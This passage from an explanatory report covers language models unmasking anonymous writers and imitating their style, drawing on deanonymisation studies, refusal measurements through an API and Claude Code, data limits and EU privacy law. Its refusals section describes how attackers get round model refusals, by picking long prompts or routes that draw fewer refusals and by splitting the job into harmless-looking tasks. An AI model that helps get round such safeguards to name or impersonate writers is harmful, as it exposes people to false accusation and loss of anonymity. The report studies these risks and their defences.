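Rewriting reduced Opus's correct answers by about 60% on the six researchers' reviews, 38% on Reddit and only 10% on papers. Much of the evidence of who wrote a paper or story is in its methods, plot or themes, which a faithful rewrite preserves. In a review, more of the evidence is in the wording. Well-known writers were the hardest to anonymize. Of 34 stories by writers Opus rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before the rewrite and an average of 27.5 after.

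These figures aren't directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' 61% and 73%, because their classifiers chose among nine or ten people, while Opus could name anyone. Argon's rewriting was also a single step that nobody had tuned against the attackers. But the stronger Fable 5.2 wasn't tested on the rewrites, and it would probably have identified more of the writers.

Writers can hide content by leaving details out or making them vaguer, such as writing "a technical job" instead of "pacemaker firmware". Language models can make these changes, and Lermen and colleagues consider this approach better suited to free text than older privacy methods, but they note that it still leaves clues in the meaning. Hiding content can also make a text less useful, since a complaint about a hospital that doesn't mention the hospital or the treatment may not be worth posting.

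### Imitating someone else

Imitating another person's style could help a writer stay anonymous, but an enemy could also imitate the writer to forge a text in their name. People tried this kind of forgery long before language models existed. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a round-the-world cruise and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart, because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

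*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes that case and tests whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, does better. The researchers used emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. For each collection, GPT-4o rewrote one stranger's text in the style of each target, using samples of the target's real writing as examples. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted for the best.

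Six verifiers, including AdHominem, LUAR, STAR and LambdaG, then compared the imitations with the targets' real texts and gave each comparison a likelihood ratio. Most ratios indicated that the texts had different authors, whatever the prompt. AdHominem was the least reliable at telling them apart, with scores often close to neutral. Imitated tweets were the easiest to reject and imitated emails the hardest.

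Some verifiers rejected imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for imitations than for real different-author pairs. Zeng and Nini suggest this is because people repeat their favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o's text was more varied than the writing it was copying. LUAR and STAR may therefore have rejected some imitations for sounding like a machine rather than for sounding unlike the target. If so, a model that repeated itself more, as people do, would be a harder test. Each collection also used only one source text, so an unusual one could have affected all of that collection's results.

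A newer model may not need writing samples. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They did this for 565 accounts, then asked Opus who had written each imitation.

| Accounts | Number | Opus named the target for at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to Opus, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
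| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Unfamiliar, but identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Unfamiliar and not identified | 149 | 0 |

The 45% shows that the model can put what it has learned about a person into new text, but it is weak evidence of a convincing forgery because the same model wrote and judged the comments. If it associates a user with constant arguments about compilers, it will write about compilers and then identify the user by that topic, even if the real person would find the comment nothing like their own. Running Zeng and Nini's six verifiers on these imitations would be a stricter test. A comment forged in a well-known user's name might fool a language model, but there is no evidence yet that it would get past a verifier with real samples to compare it with.

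### Refusals by models

AI companies can train their models to decline to name authors, and the models sometimes refuse. Through the programming interface, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on under 2% of all the texts. Fable gave no answer on 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through that interface, but on 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

To study the difference, Desai and colleagues ran Fable on 500 Reddit comments, a sample that favoured users it could recognise. They used either a short question ("Which Reddit user wrote this comment?") or the long prompt from their main experiment, which requests a detailed analysis first. In Claude Code, they replaced the tool's instructions and removed the account holder's email address, so neither explains the difference.

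| Prompt | Access | Named someone | Named the right user | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Programming interface | 296 | 157 | 77 |
| Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 |
| Long | Programming interface | 480 | 181 | 16 |
| Long | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 |

With the short question, using Claude Code cut the number of correctly named users from 157 to 22, so refusals can protect people when a model applies them consistently. With the long prompt, this protection mostly disappeared. Fable named 189 fewer people through Claude Code, but only 36 of those names would have been correct. The refusals therefore prevented many false accusations but left most of the recognisable users exposed. Fable's usual stated reason for refusing on Reddit was the harm of naming the wrong person.

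An attacker can choose the prompt and route that lead to the fewest refusals. Attacks made of several steps are even harder to refuse, because the model may never receive a request to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues point out that their attack asks models to summarise profiles and compute embeddings, which ordinary customers also request. Li's attack on the Anthropic interviews avoided the safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. A company can also do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download, although the downloadable model that Desai and colleagues tested on human authors named few of them.

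### Limits on data and deletion

To make large searches harder, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast programs can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. An attacker without a copy of a forum can't compare an anonymous profile with all 89,000 of its users. These limits don't affect existing copies, and they do little against an agent that reads a few public pages, which Lermen and colleagues estimate costs $1 to $4 per person. AI companies could also watch for customers who use their models to unmask people.

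Researchers had already concluded that the only effective defence for structured data, such as film ratings, was generally not to release it. Lermen and colleagues think we should also reconsider releasing text, but people visit forums to read the posts.

Deleting old posts protects a writer from an attacker who has to look them up, provided nobody kept a copy, but not from a model already trained on them. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly in response to each text, so no single entry holds what one person wrote. To remove a writer's influence reliably, a company would have to retrain the model without their posts. A later model may be less able to recognize the writer if its training data was collected after the deletion, but that data may still include older copies. Desai and colleagues therefore describe people with large public footprints as permanently exposed.

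### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Under its preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, including the cost, the time and the technology available. The answer can therefore change as technology improves. An unsigned review that an investigator would have needed weeks to trace may have been anonymous in 2020, but it may become personal data once a model can name its writer for a few cents.

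The EU Court of Justice applied this test in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without telling the writers beforehand that it might do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected. The case fell under a parallel regulation for those institutions, which defines personal data in the same way.

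The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. Whether a coded comment is personal data for a company that receives it depends on whether that company could reasonably identify the writer. But the Board could identify the writers, so it had to inform them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

The first point favours anonymous writers, since most of what they post is opinion. The second could help either side. A recipient without the key to the codes can argue that it holds anonymous text. But the case concerned codes, not writing style, and that argument is harder to make if a cheap model can name some of the writers. The recipient can't easily tell in advance which writers a model would recognise, so it is safer to treat every comment as personal data.

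The law doesn't cover purely personal activity, so a rejected author who privately asks a chatbot who wrote a review is probably outside it, at least until they publish the name. It gives people a right to have their data erased, but that right is hard to enforce on a model's weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and left regulators to decide case by case.

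The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the Commission's proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person. The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymised data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

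Critics still see risks in the member states' version, which the privacy group noyb says creates "massive loopholes for AI". Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and the Parliament still have to agree on a text, so the old definition and the court's reading of it apply for now.
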